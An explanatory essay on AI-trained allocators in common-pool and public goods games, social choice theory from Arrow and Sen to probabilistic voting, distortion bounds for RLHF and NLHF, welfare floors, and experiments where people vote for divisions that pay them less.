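Tacchetti and colleagues argue that social policies gain legitimacy from being transparent, and that nobody yet knows how to make powerful neural networks easy to understand. The common-pool researchers got around this by writing a simple rule that imitates the trained allocator. Their "interpolating" rule uses the formula above but lets the weight on equal sharing change with the pool:

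$$w = \left(\frac{R}{200}\right)^{22}$$

The large exponent makes payouts nearly proportional unless the pool is almost full.

| Coins in the pool | Weight on equal sharing | Payout to a player who returned nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 50 |
| 190 | 0.32 | 15.4 |
| 180 | 0.10 | 4.4 |
| 150 | 0.002 | 0.07 |

When the free rider in the earlier example keeps all 50 coins, the pool falls to 150 and her next payout is practically zero. If the other three return 80 percent of what they get, the pool rises to 168, where she still receives less than one coin, and then to 187, where she receives about 11. After missing two rounds, she can start contributing again. The rule doesn't have to track what anyone did before the last round, because the size of the pool shows whether the group has recovered.

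The researchers chose an exponent of 22 because it produced the highest surplus of the many they tried on virtual players. Lower exponents did worse because they let excluded players back in while the pool was still small and payouts were too low for them to take part properly. So the interpolating rule, like the trained allocator, was optimized for payoffs rather than equality or popularity.

In Experiment 2, new groups played under the proportional rule, the interpolating rule or the original trained allocator, which was a neural network. The interpolating rule and the trained allocator both produced more surplus than the proportional rule, with no reliable difference between them. The interpolating rule also had the lowest Gini coefficient. At this stage, there was no obvious reason to use the trained allocator instead of the interpolating rule, although the researchers had needed the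 allocator to find that rule.

### More surplus, lower ratings

For Experiment 3, the researchers trained new virtual players on 990 games, including games under the good mechanisms, and used these players to train a new allocator. They then tested the new allocator and the interpolating rule in 80 groups each to compare them.

The new allocator met its objective, producing slightly more surplus than the interpolating rule. But the rule divided the surplus more equally, and players rated it more highly. They considered it fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and were more willing to play with it again.

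The published test statistics, from 80 games under each mechanism, imply that a randomly chosen game under the new allocator had about a 61 percent chance of producing a higher surplus than a randomly chosen game under the interpolating rule. It had about a 76 percent chance of being less equal. The difference in equality was therefore much clearer than the difference in surplus, and the players who preferred the interpolating rule were not choosing a mechanism that left the group poor.

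Each participant played under only one of the mechanisms and then rated it on eight statements, using a five-point scale. The statements included that the policy was fair, that it was easy to understand, and that the participant would like to play with this "manager" again. The researchers then compared the two groups' average ratings. These ratings don't show that people chose to earn less, because nobody saw both mechanisms or knew what the other one would have paid. In the vote-trained study, by contrast, people tried both mechanisms, and their votes affected which one they played next for money.

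Even a participant who cared only about her own payoff could have had reason to prefer the interpolating rule. Suppose four players end with 700, 350, 300 and 150 coins under one mechanism and with 360 each under another. The first produces a larger surplus, 1,500 coins against 1,440, but three of the four players earn more under the second. The data from Experiment 3 are public, so somebody could check whether this happened there by comparing the ratings of people who earned similar amounts.

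The explanations that people read before playing may also have made the interpolating rule seem easier to understand. Players under that rule learned that everyone would be paid when the pool was high, and that payments would go mainly to those who returned the most when it was low. Players under the trained allocator learned only that it aimed to let all players make as much money as possible. The researchers made this message less informative on purpose, because nobody could have summed up the network's policy as neatly. The ratings therefore compare the mechanisms together with their explanations, not the mechanisms alone.

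Explanations can also affect judgements of fairness. In *Grading by AI makes me feel fairer*, college students judged evaluations by teachers and by algorithms in imagined situations, some described with an explanation and some without. Perceived fairness had a correlation of about 0.6 with the presence of an explanation, and of between 0.1 and 0.2 in size with the type of evaluator. Grading an imagined student is quite different from dividing real money, but an effect anywhere near this large could account for much of the preference in Experiment 3.

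Another possibility is that the trained allocator did treat some people unfairly. Koster and colleagues found that it sometimes excluded players who had just returned a sizable amount, while the interpolating rule did not. Excluding them may have raised the total, but a player who gave generously and then received nothing would have a legitimate complaint. If she had also read that the allocator's aim was for everyone to make as much money as possible, she may have felt misled.

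The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because the interpolating rule was at once better explained, more equal and more predictable. A useful follow-up would run the same rule with and without its explanation, then let people who had tried both mechanisms choose one for a further paid game. Other experiments provide general evidence on why people accept smaller payoffs. This experiment does show that a surplus objective can miss things that matter to people, since the allocator's score included no ratings.

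### Does experience change the result?

People played only one game in the first three experiments, so they may not have had time to understand the mechanisms. The allocator was also maximizing something slightly different from what people were paid. To stop players from planning around the end of the game, the researchers paid them only for the rounds up to a randomly chosen one, so the first round always counted and the fortieth had a 1 in 40 chance of counting. The allocator's score was based on the coins earned in the game, with every round weighted equally.

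Experiment 4 dealt with both problems. Eighty new groups played three games in a row and were paid for every round. Half played under the new allocator and half under the proportional rule. The groups under the proportional rule also read an explanation that they needed to keep no more than 29 percent of each payout. The new allocator produced more surplus in all three games. Its advantage grew because surplus rose from the first game to the third under the allocator and fell under the proportional rule, where knowing the sustainable share evidently didn't help people stick to it.

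This makes it unlikely that the allocator succeeded only because people were confused. But the experiment left out the interpolating rule, which was the allocator's main competitor. With more practice, people might have learned to like the allocator better, or found ways to exploit it.

### Payoffs on a network

*Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* applies a similar objective to simulated populations. Each of 50 individuals is at the centre of a local pool shared with their neighbours, so someone with many neighbours belongs to many pools. Individuals contribute to all their pools or to none, and they tend to copy neighbours who are doing better. The planner divides each pool, and its reward is the average amount of resources individuals hold.

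Equal sharing again led to collapse. Proportional sharing kept about half of the population contributing, but with a Gini coefficient of about 0.65. On networks with a few highly connected hubs, the trained planner got nearly everyone to contribute, and the Gini coefficient was about 0.3. According to the paper's appendix, the reward doesn't guarantee such a result, since a high average payoff can coexist with great inequality.

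These simulations do not independently support the common-pool study, because the planner learned partly by imitating a version of the interpolating rule. Training failed in all eight runs when the planner had no rules to imitate, and again in all eight when it could imitate only equal and proportional sharing. When the researchers added the interpolating rule, seven of the eight runs succeeded. The imitation faded out halfway through training, so the planner did not simply copy the rule, but it apparently needed the rule to get started.

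Here too the researchers replaced the planner with a simpler rule. They fitted it to the planner's choices, using how many resources a local group has and how many neighbours the person at its centre has. In much longer simulations on new networks, the rule kept contributions high on every type of network, while the planner became unstable on some. On the networks with hubs, the rule's Gini coefficient was 0.28, about the same as in a simulation where everyone contributes and every pool is split equally. Inequality remains even with equal splits because people with more neighbours draw on more pools.

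## When does winning votes also serve welfare?

The vote-trained and payoff-trained allocators learned partly similar policies. This could be specific to these games, or competing for votes could generally lead an allocator to choose divisions that are good for people. Economists studied this question long before anyone trained an allocator, usually by looking at political parties. Their answer depends on how a person's vote responds to how much that person stands to gain.

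"Good for people" here means a high total utility. A person's utility is a number for how good an outcome is for them, not how much money it brings them. Most of this theory uses the total, though utilities can be combined in other ways.

### Dividing a fixed sum by majority

Suppose three people have 12 coins to divide, and each votes for whichever of two divisions gives them more. The equal split (4, 4, 4) loses to (6, 6, 0) by two votes to one. (6, 6, 0) loses to (9, 0, 3), which the first and third people prefer. But (9, 0, 3) loses to (4, 4, 4), because the second and third people do better under the equal split. The majority preferences form a cycle, although each person's preferences are consistent.

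A longer list of divisions doesn't help. In any division among three or more people, we can take the coins from someone who has some and share them among all the others. Everyone but that person gains, so the new division wins the vote. Every division therefore loses to some other division, and there is no Condorcet winner. This is true even if the person who loses the coins is the poorest.

Without a Condorcet winner, the result can depend on the order of the votes. If the group first votes between (4, 4, 4) and (6, 6, 0), and then between the winner and (9, 0, 3), it ends up with (9, 0, 3). If the group votes between (6, 6, 0) and (9, 0, 3) first, it ends up with (4, 4, 4). Whoever sets the order can choose between these results.

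This is compatible with the tournament in the Democratic AI study, where the liberal egalitarian rule beat every other entrant. The mechanisms in that tournament paid everyone by one formula based on contributions and endowments, so none of them could take one poor player's coins and give them to two others in the same position. The sum to divide also wasn't fixed, because it depended on how players responded.

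A lottery can also resolve a cycle. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called maximal lotteries, which picks an option at random, with probabilities set so that no other lottery over the options would beat this one on average. In the cycle above, every division wins one contest and loses one by the same margin, so each gets a probability of one third. The first person can then expect 6.3 coins, the second 3.3 and the third 2.3. These amounts are unequal entirely because of which divisions are on the list.

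### What rankings leave out

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the trouble goes beyond majority voting. His theorem covers any rule that turns people's rankings of three or more options into one overall ranking. Arrow asked for four things:

- The rule works for every possible set of individual rankings, and its overall ranking never contains a cycle.
- If everyone ranks X above Y, the overall ranking does too.
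- The overall order of X and Y depends only on how people rank those two, not on where they place some third option.
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose strict preferences always become the overall ranking whatever the others want.

No rule for a finite group of people can meet all of these conditions. Majority voting fails because it can produce cycles. The Borda count, which awards points by rank, avoids cycles but breaks the third condition. Suppose the three people use it to choose between (6, 6, 0) and (4, 4, 4), with one point for each first place. The unequal division wins by two points to one. Suppose the ballot then gains two more options, (3, 3, 2) and (2, 2, 1), which waste coins and leave everybody worse off than the equal split. With four options, a first place earns three points, a second place two and a third place one. The first two people rank the wasteful divisions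 last, but the third person prefers both of them to (6, 6, 0), which gives her nothing. The equal split now wins by seven points to six, although nobody has changed their mind about the original pair.

Amartya Sen, another economist, traced Arrow's result to how little information the rule receives. A ranking shows which option a person prefers, but not how strongly, or whether one person's gain is larger than another's loss. In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), Sen proved that measuring the strength of each person's preferences doesn't remove the impossibility if the measurements of different people remain incomparable. Acceptable rules become possible once we can compare people. We can add up utilities if we can compare the size of their gains and losses. Comparing how well off they are lets us apply maximin, which chooses the option that is best for the worst-off person.

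A single vote between two divisions contains even less information than a full ranking. But many votes together may reveal something about how strongly people prefer one division to the other, if people vote more reliably when they have more at stake.

### When votes rise smoothly with gains

Peter Coughlin and Shmuel Nitzan (1981) and Assar Lindbeck and Jörgen Weibull (1987) built probabilistic voting models of elections on this idea. In these models, a larger gain makes a vote more likely but never certain, because loyalty, habit or a mistake may lead a person to vote the other way.

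Suppose that two candidates, A and B, each propose a division of the same sum. Person $i$ would get $x_i$ from A and $y_i$ from B, and has utility $u_i$. The probability of a vote for A is $F(u_i(x_i)-u_i(y_i))$, where $F$ is a smooth rising curve with $F(0)=1/2$. The number of votes A can expect is

$$V=\sum_i F\big(u_i(x_i)-u_i(y_i)\big)$$

A small extra payment to person $i$ raises $V$ at a rate that is the product of two things: how much a little more utility changes that person's vote, and how much utility a little more money brings. If this rate were higher for one person than for another, A could gain votes by moving money between them. So at A's best division, the rate must be the same number $\lambda$ for everybody who receives something:

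$$F'\big(u_i(x_i)-u_i(y_i)\big)\,u_i'(x_i)=\lambda$$

B faces the same problem. When both choose the same division, every utility difference is zero, and $F'(0)$ is the same for everyone. The condition then requires only that $u_i'(x_i)$, the utility of a little more money, be equal across people. A planner maximizing total utility would reach the same condition, so competition leads candidates who care only about votes to the division with the most welfare.

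This first-order condition rules out small improvements. It doesn't rule out a big change, such as taking everything from one person. To exclude that, each further coin for a person must bring in fewer votes than the one before, so that $V$ is concave in A's payments. With $\Delta_i$ for the utility difference, this means

$$F''(\Delta_i)\,u_i'(x_i)^2+F'(\Delta_i)\,u_i''(x_i)\le 0$$

The second term is negative if money has diminishing returns. The first can be positive because the usual vote curve, the logistic, is S-shaped, meaning it is concave for gains but convex for losses. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) also uses this property in its proofs. Once a person is losing a lot, taking more from them loses the candidate few additional votes, so the candidate may do best to give up on that person's vote. Diminishing returns have to be strong enough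 to outweigh this incentive.

The 12-coin example shows both possibilities. Let each person's utility be the square root of their coins, and let the probability of a vote be $1/(1+e^{-k\Delta})$, where the slope $k$ sets how sharply votes respond. Under (4, 4, 4) everyone has a utility of 2, for a total of 6, the highest possible. Under (6, 6, 0) two people have 2.45 and the third has 0, for a total of 4.90. If one candidate offers (4, 4, 4) and the other offers (6, 6, 0), the second candidate can expect the following votes.

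| Slope $k$ | Chance of a vote from each person with 6 coins | Chance of a vote from the person with none | Expected votes out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 12% | 1.34 |
| 2.4 | 75% | 0.8% | 1.50 |
| 5 | 90% | less than 0.1% | 1.81 |

When votes respond gently, the third person's large loss costs more votes than the two small gains bring in, and the equal split wins. When votes respond sharply, the third vote is lost and the other two are nearly safe. For a rival to the equal split, the concavity condition works out as

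$$k\sqrt{x_i}\,\tanh\!\Big(\tfrac{k(2-\sqrt{x_i})}{2}\Big)\le 1$$

With a slope of 1, the left side never exceeds 0.46, so no division can beat (4, 4, 4). With a slope of 5, it reaches about 6.4. As the slope grows without limit, the model becomes ordinary majority voting and the cycles return.

Even when the condition holds, what the candidates maximize depends on how people vote. In Coughlin and Nitzan's model, the chance of a vote for A is A's share of the two utilities, $u_i(x_i)/(u_i(x_i)+u_i(y_i))$. This is a logistic function of the difference between the *logarithms* of the utilities, so competition maximizes the sum of the logarithms. That is the same as maximizing the product of the utilities, which economists call Nash social welfare. Maximizing the product protects people from being left with nothing much more than maximizing the sum does, since a single zero makes the whole product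 zero. But voters' habits determine whether candidates maximize a sum or a product, and those habits are not a moral reason to prefer either one.

Lindbeck and Weibull's model also lets some people's votes respond more sharply to utility than others'. The candidates then maximize a weighted sum of utilities, with the largest weights on the most responsive voters. Suppose the first of the three people has a slope of 0.5 and the others have slopes of 0.25. Both candidates offer (8, 2, 2), and total utility falls from 6 to 5.66. The first person gets four times as much as anyone else because they are a swing voter, even though they don't need it more. So competing for votes maximizes total utility only if a unit of utility changes everybody's vote by the same amount.

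### Votes that depend on relative payouts

The virtual players in the Democratic AI study fit part of this theory, since their votes followed a logistic curve in relative payouts. In an even contest, one more coin adds 0.0875 expected votes if it goes to a player endowed with 4 coins, which is 2.5 times the 0.035 it adds if it goes to a player endowed with 10.

Near an even contest, an allocator trained on these votes roughly maximizes the sum of relative payouts, $\sum_i y_i/e_i$. There is a welfare argument for these weights if utility is the natural logarithm of a person's coins. A little extra money is then worth 1/4 per coin to somebody with four coins and 1/10 to somebody with ten, the same ratio of 2.5 as in the voting formula. But under logarithmic utility the poorer person's priority shrinks as she catches up, while in the voting formula her tenth extra coin adds as much to her relative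 payout as the first.

That is a problem for the theory, because the concavity condition fails without diminishing returns. If utility is the number of coins, (6, 6, 0) is expected to win 1.78 of the three votes against (4, 4, 4) with a slope of 1, and still slightly more than half, or 1.5, with a slope of 0.1. Two gains of 2 coins always win more votes than one loss of 4 coins loses, since the curve flattens as gains and losses grow. The design of the game prevented the Democratic AI allocator from exploiting this by taking coins from one poor player to give to two others. The allocator had to treat players in identical positions identically, and it risked losing future contributions from anyone it left with nothing.

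The theory also assumes that both candidates keep adjusting to each other. The Democratic AI allocator trained against a fixed rival, so close votes influenced its policy much more than nearly certain ones, regardless of the voter's need. In *HCMD-zero*, the allocator trained against copies of itself, which is closer to the competition that economists had in mind.

### How much welfare can votes lose?

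Consider two plans for 100 people. Under the first, 51 of them gain 1 each. Under the second, the other 49 gain 10 each. If everybody votes for the plan that benefits them, the first wins by 51 to 49, and the group gains 51 when it could have gained 490. The vote count contains no trace of the tenfold difference in what people had at stake. (Whether a majority is entitled to decide anyway is a separate question.)

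Probabilistic voting can recover some of this information. With a logistic slope of 1, about 14 of the 51 people with little at stake vote for the second plan, as do nearly all of the 49, so it wins by about 63 votes to 37. It keeps winning until the slope reaches about 3.9, beyond which too few of the 51 vote for it to give it a majority.

Researchers have recently studied this loss in the training of language models. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a single score to all the comparisons and train the model to raise it. Halpern and colleagues explain that, under idealized conditions, this score ranks answers as the Borda count would. A newer method, Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), is designed to find the maximal lottery instead. Neither method preserves a close division of opinion between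 two options. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which both methods always choose the leading option, however small its lead.

The standard measure of the loss is **distortion**. It is the total utility of the best option divided by the total utility of the option that the voting rule picks, in the worst case over all the utilities that people might have. A perfect rule would have a distortion of 1. In the example with 51 and 49 people, the ratio is 490/51, or about 9.6, so a rule that always follows the majority has a distortion of at least that much.

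If people always rank options exactly by their utility, the bounds on distortion are poor. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) recount in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that the distortion of any deterministic rule grows at least with the square of the number of options, even under the usual assumptions that put people's utilities on a common scale. For the Borda count, and for every rule that always elects a Condorcet winner when there is one, distortion is unbounded.

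Gölz and colleagues then assume that votes are probabilistic. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, each person makes one comparison, and votes follow a logistic curve with slope $\beta$. Even with an unlimited number of people, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

when there are many options. Maximal lotteries, and therefore NLHF, achieve exactly this. Alipour and Goyal prove that the Borda count guarantees at most twice as much, a large improvement on the earlier bound, which grew with $\beta^2$. The same guarantee holds for the Copeland rule, which picks the option that wins the most two-way contests.

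| Slope $\beta$ | Best guarantee that any rule can give | Guarantee for the Borda and Copeland rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 2.16 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 5.07 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 10.00 |

A distortion of 2.53 means that the group could lose up to 60 percent of the utility it could have had. The proof of the lower bound shows how this loss can arise. Suppose that $\beta$ is 5 and just under 20 percent of people get a utility of 1 from option Z and nothing from any other option. The rest get 0.1 from every option except Z, and nothing from Z. When Z is compared with any other option, the minority's strong preference for Z offsets the majority's weak preference against it, and the vote splits 50–50. All other contests are tied as well. Nobody could therefore tell from the votes, however many there were, that Z brings about 2.5 times as much utility as each of its rivals.

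The cause is again the flattening of the curve. A utility difference of 1 is ten times as large as a difference of 0.1, but with this slope it shifts the probability of a vote only about four times as far. Halpern and colleagues state that, in general, comparisons can reliably identify the option with the most welfare only if the probability of a vote rises linearly with the gain. Noisier votes keep people on the nearly straight middle part of the curve, so the best possible distortion approaches 1 as $\beta$ approaches 0. However, far more people then have to vote before the noise averages out.

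These assumptions also change which voting rules look good. Plurality voting, which elects the option with the most first choices, has the best possible distortion among rules without randomness when people vote exactly by utility. Alipour and Goyal show that when votes are probabilistic, its distortion grows exponentially with $\beta$ until the number of options limits it, because similar options split the vote. Gölz and colleagues construct cases in which the distortion of RLHF also grows exponentially, while NLHF keeps its guarantee, if developers require the trained model to stay close to the original one, as they usually do.

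A system can do well on average and still serve one group badly. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, designed a method that gives the optimal guarantee to every group on a list at once, even if the groups overlap. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person. Distortion in the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 under NLHF. The method works by giving different people different options. This is easy for a chatbot because one person's answer takes nothing away from anyone else's. But coins and kidneys are scarce, so an allocator that gives one group what it wants has less for the others.

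Distortion also measures the worst case, and an allocator may have more information than these rules use. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain conditions, two comparisons per person instead of one can be enough to identify how preferences are distributed, and that the time people take to answer can indicate how strongly they feel. In a game played for money, the researchers know whether each voter gained 1 coin or 10 without having to guess from a vote, but they still need to know what the money is worth to each person.

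### Maximizing welfare with a limit on harm

If votes lose intensity, a designer could try to measure intensity and maximize welfare directly. In the choice between two plans for 100 people, this would favour the 49, but in other cases it would sacrifice a few people for small benefits to many. A proposal from August 2026 adds a limit on such harm. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, maximize a weighted sum of utilities on the condition that nobody's welfare falls below a chosen floor:

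$$\max \sum_n w_n U_n \quad\text{subject to}\quad U_n\ge b_n \text{ for every person } n$$

Here $U_n$ is how much better person $n$ does under the system than if it decided every case by tossing a coin, $w_n$ is the person's weight and $b_n$ is the floor. A floor of zero means nobody does worse than under coin tosses. The same method works for groups if the designer replaces a person's preferences with the group's average.

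To make this problem solvable, they describe each option by a list of features, such as how long a patient has waited, and assume that a person's utility is a weighted sum of those features. One list of numbers then summarizes the effects of all the system's decisions. It gives the average amount of each feature that the system delivers compared with coin tosses. Each person's welfare is a weighted sum of these numbers, so the total and the floors are linear, and standard linear programming finds the best policy.

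An invented example shows what a floor does. A system weights three people equally and faces two kinds of decision, each with two options. Each of the first two rows gives the effect of always picking the first option in one kind of decision.

| Policy | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First option in decisions of kind X | +3 | +3 | −4 | +2 |
| First option in decisions of kind Y | −1 | 0 | +2 | +1 |
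| Both, with no floor | +2 | +3 | −2 | +3 |
| Best policy with a floor of zero | +0.5 | +1.5 | 0 | +2 |

With no floor, the system always picks the first option and Person 3 loses 2. With a floor of zero, it picks the first option in only 75 percent of the decisions of kind X. Person 3 breaks even, and the total falls from 3 to 2. The designer could get the same result with no floor by counting Person 3's utility 1.5 times. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this holds generally, with extra weight going only to people whom the floor actually protects. A floor can also be too high to meet, since no policy in this case gives all three people more than about 0.29.

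Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, prove a similar result about dividing a limited budget for collecting people's preferences as training data. Maximizing average utility can leave a group below a minimum that the budget could have covered, but some choice of group weights gives an allocation that meets every group's minimum. In their study, "utility" means how accurately the data represent a person's preferences, not how well the person's life goes.

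Wojtowicz and colleagues illustrate their limits on harm with the preferences of 2,387 people over answers from language models. Maximizing total welfare left some people worse off than coin tosses would have, and so did RLHF. The limits prevented these losses but lowered average welfare, and stricter limits lowered it more. This reduction was due to a small number of people whose preferences conflicted with most others'.

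Their figures for kidneys and food concern another mechanism, random dictatorship, which picks one participant at random and decides as that person would. It gives nobody a reason to lie about their preferences, but it can lose a lot of welfare. If it divided the 12 coins among three self-interested people, one would take everything, and total utility would be 3.46 instead of 6. The losses were smaller when people made decisions about others. In the kidney data, respondents chose between pairs of patients who differed in features such as life years gained and years of waiting, and random dictatorship lost 15.7 percent of the best possible welfare. In the food data, 19 people connected with the charity 412 Food Rescue chose which of two recipients should get a donation, and the loss was 31.0 percent.

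Wojtowicz and colleagues attribute the limited losses to people in these two settings mostly agreeing on which features should count in a recipient's favour and disagreeing about how much. This can't be the whole explanation, because the loss for food was larger than the 26.0 percent for language-model answers, where people disagreed more about whether a feature should count for or against an answer. The size of the majorities is a better guide, since the loss was smaller where majorities were larger across all four of the study's datasets. The average decision split people by about 83 to 17 for kidneys and 76 to 24 for food.

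"Welfare" in these results means how well a policy matches the views of the people surveyed. A limit on harm would protect a respondent who strongly disagrees with the policy, but not a patient who never gets a kidney. To protect patients, a designer would have to include the patients' own utilities in the calculation, which are much harder to measure.

The assumption of linear utility worked fairly well. When the researchers let the value of each feature rise or fall at a changing rate, predictions improved for kidneys, from 87.8 to 89.1 percent of choices correct, but got worse for food. If people's real utilities had this more complicated form, a system that assumed linear ones would lose only about 1 percent of welfare in either case. The method also requires knowing which decisions the system will face, and it can't correct for a morally important feature missing from the list.

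Comparing people is the harder problem, and Sen's diagnosis applies to it. The method infers how strongly people hold their preferences from how consistently they choose. Someone who answers carelessly therefore looks like someone who cares little, and has less influence on the total. Respondents in the kidney study who saw the same question twice changed their answer 6.9 percent of the time, and their choices alone do not reveal whether they were indifferent or inattentive.

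Counting intensity also gives people a reason to exaggerate. In the invented case above, suppose Person 3 reports a loss of 5 from decisions of kind X when her true loss is 4. To keep her reported welfare at zero, the system picks the first option in 70 percent of those decisions instead of 75. Her true gain rises from 0 to 0.4, while the total falls from 2 to 1.8. Random dictatorship avoids this problem because it ignores intensity, but for the same reason it can waste a lot of welfare.

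Finally, the framework treats the set of possible outcomes as fixed. That is reasonable for donated kidneys, whose number depends little on how the system ranks patients. But in the public goods game, a guaranteed minimum payout would also protect free riders, and once players noticed, they could contribute less and shrink the fund.

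## Why do people choose divisions that pay them less?

The voting models above assume that people know how much each division would give them and care only about their own share, but neither assumption always holds. In the common-pool study, players rated a simple rule higher than a trained allocator that produced slightly more surplus, and in other experiments people vote for options that leave them with less money. Some of these voters misjudge what will happen, while others knowingly accept less because they care about what other people get.

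People may choose a lower payoff by mistake or because it fits their values. Anyone who trains an allocator on their votes needs to know which, because copying mistakes gives people results they didn't want, and "correcting" their values overrules them.

### Voting for the worse game

*The Demand for Bad Policy when Voters Underappreciate Equilibrium Effects* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Eyster, 2018) provides the clearest evidence of error. In the experiment, 768 students at Berkeley and Brown University played a game in pairs, with each player choosing to cooperate or defect. The game had two versions. The second had the same payoffs as the first, minus a tax of 1 point for cooperating or 4 points for defecting. Nobody received the tax.

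| Your points when... | Both cooperate | Only you cooperate | Only the other cooperates | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without taxes | 9 | 3 | 11 | 5 |
| With taxes | 8 | 2 | 7 | 1 |

The taxes lower every payoff. But with them, a player always earns 1 point more by cooperating than by defecting, instead of 2 points less. Two self-interested players therefore end up with 8 points each in the taxed game, compared with 5 each in the untaxed one.

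Most students played five rounds of the untaxed game, with a new partner each time, and then voted on which version to play for the next five. In some groups the majority decided, and in others a randomly picked student's vote did. Overall, 53.6 percent of voters chose the untaxed game, which paid less. In the rounds after the vote, players in the taxed game cooperated 96 percent of the time and earned 7.74 points per round, while those in the untaxed game cooperated 23 percent of the time and earned 5.90 points.

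The voters could see how many points the tax would take from them, but they underestimated how much it would change other people's behavior. A voter who knows that she will defect without taxes and cooperate with them can expect $5+6p$ points in the untaxed game and $2+6q$ in the taxed one, where $p$ and $q$ are the chances that her partner cooperates in each. The taxed game is better for her if $q$ exceeds $p$ by more than 0.5. When a computer assigned the games at random, the actual gap was 0.76. Voters with the same previous experience guessed 0.35 on average, about half of that.

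To rule out the possibility that people first chose a game and then adjusted their guesses to justify the choice, Dal Bó and colleagues ran another experiment with 192 students. A computer played the partner, cooperating as often as certain earlier groups had, and the rules fixed the student's own moves. Before voting, half of the students saw figures from two earlier groups, one in each game, that had both cooperated 50 percent of the time. The other half saw figures from groups that had cooperated 17 percent of the time in the untaxed game and 83 percent in the taxed one. Of the students who saw equal rates, 76 percent voted for the untaxed game, compared with about 42 percent of the others. Concern for others can't explain these votes, because nobody else's earnings depended on them.

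Some students started with the taxed game and read about the change as a subsidy. Half of them still voted to switch to the version that paid less, so the problem also wasn't just a preference for a familiar game or dislike of the word "tax".

Experience did reduce these mistakes. In groups that voted again before each of the last five rounds, support for the untaxed game fell from 51 to 28 percent. Voters in the Democratic AI study had already played under both mechanisms, which should have prevented many such mistakes. People who pick between two benefit schemes in a survey have only read descriptions of them, so they don't have that experience to draw on.

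A designer can also make a good policy easier to vote for. In *A Remedy to the Demand for Bad Policy*, Ghidoni, Immordino and Roberti (2026) changed the incentives in a reform so that it would appeal even to voters with mistaken beliefs about how others would react. In their experiment, a tax that raised welfare won 27.5 percent support. Support rose to 41.7 percent when the new incentives were added to the tax, and a reform that used only those incentives won 70 percent. Most of the increase came from voters with mistaken beliefs. An allocator trained to win votes from descriptions could likewise learn to propose bad mechanisms that look good to these voters, since such mechanisms also win.

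### Avoiding sanctions, then choosing them

Another well-known experiment seems at first to show the same error. Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach published it in 2006, and Gürerk describes it in *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* (2007). Eighty-four people in groups of 12 played a public goods game for 30 rounds. At the start of each round, everyone chose between a community with sanctions and one without. In the community with sanctions, a player could spend one token to make another member lose three tokens or gain one.

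In the first round, 37 percent of participants chose the sanctioning community, but 93 percent did in the last. By then, its members were contributing almost everything they had, and the few people left in the other community were contributing nothing.

The people who avoided the sanctioning community at first may not have been mistaken. Its members spent so much on punishment in the first round that they earned 38.1 tokens on average, compared with 44.4 in the other community. High contributors in the sanctioning community began to earn more than free riders in the other one only in the fifth round. A shrewd player might have let others pay for the early punishment and joined afterwards.

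Gürerk tested whether ignorance was part of the reason by giving 72 new participants the average results of earlier games before they began. This version allowed punishment but not rewards. In the first round, 54 percent of those with the information chose the punishment community, compared with 31 percent of those without it. Average earnings over the whole game were also higher with the information, at 47.1 tokens per round compared with 44.5. So some of the reluctance to choose that community came from not knowing the likely results.

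The initial reluctance may also have been specific to the original participants. Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues repeated the 2006 experiment with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories for *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (2023). In every laboratory, more than half chose sanctions in the first round, although sanctions again paid less at that stage. The later success of sanctions replicated much better. By the final round, between 64 and 97 percent of participants had chosen them, and five laboratories met all the criteria the researchers had set in advance for a successful replication.

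These players saw the results of both communities after every round and could move at no cost. Few public policies are so easy to compare. The game was also long enough for later gains to make up for the early losses. This matters because Alsobay and colleagues found that punishment lowered earnings on average across their many versions of the game.

### Paying for equality

People also accept lower payoffs when they understand the consequences perfectly well. The best-known model of this behaviour comes from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*. In a group of $n$ people with payoffs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the utility of person $i$ is

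$$U_i = x_i-\frac{\alpha_i}{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\max(x_j-x_i,0)-\frac{\beta_i}{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\max(x_i-x_j,0)$$

The first sum adds up how far the person is behind everyone who has more, and $\alpha_i$ is the weight on being behind. The second adds up how far the person is ahead of everyone who has less, and $\beta_i$ is the weight on being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that $\beta_i$ is no larger than $\alpha_i$, so people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead. They also assume that $\beta_i$ is at least 0 and less than 1, so nobody would throw away a coin just to reduce their lead.

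Suppose everyone puts a weight of 1 on being behind and 0 on being ahead. A proposal would replace the earlier Plan A, which pays (20, 6, 5, 5), with 5 coins for each person.

| Person | Payoff in Plan A | Average distance behind the others | Utility in Plan A | Utility with 5 coins each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 4.67 | 1.33 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 5.33 | −0.33 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 5.33 | −0.33 | 5 |

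The proposal wins by three votes to one. Person 2 votes to lose a coin, and Persons 3 and 4 vote for a change that brings them no coins. The group loses 16 coins and nobody gains any. Philosophers call this levelling down and often cite it as an objection to equality as an aim. The same three people would even vote for 2 coins each, which would cut the total from 36 to 8.

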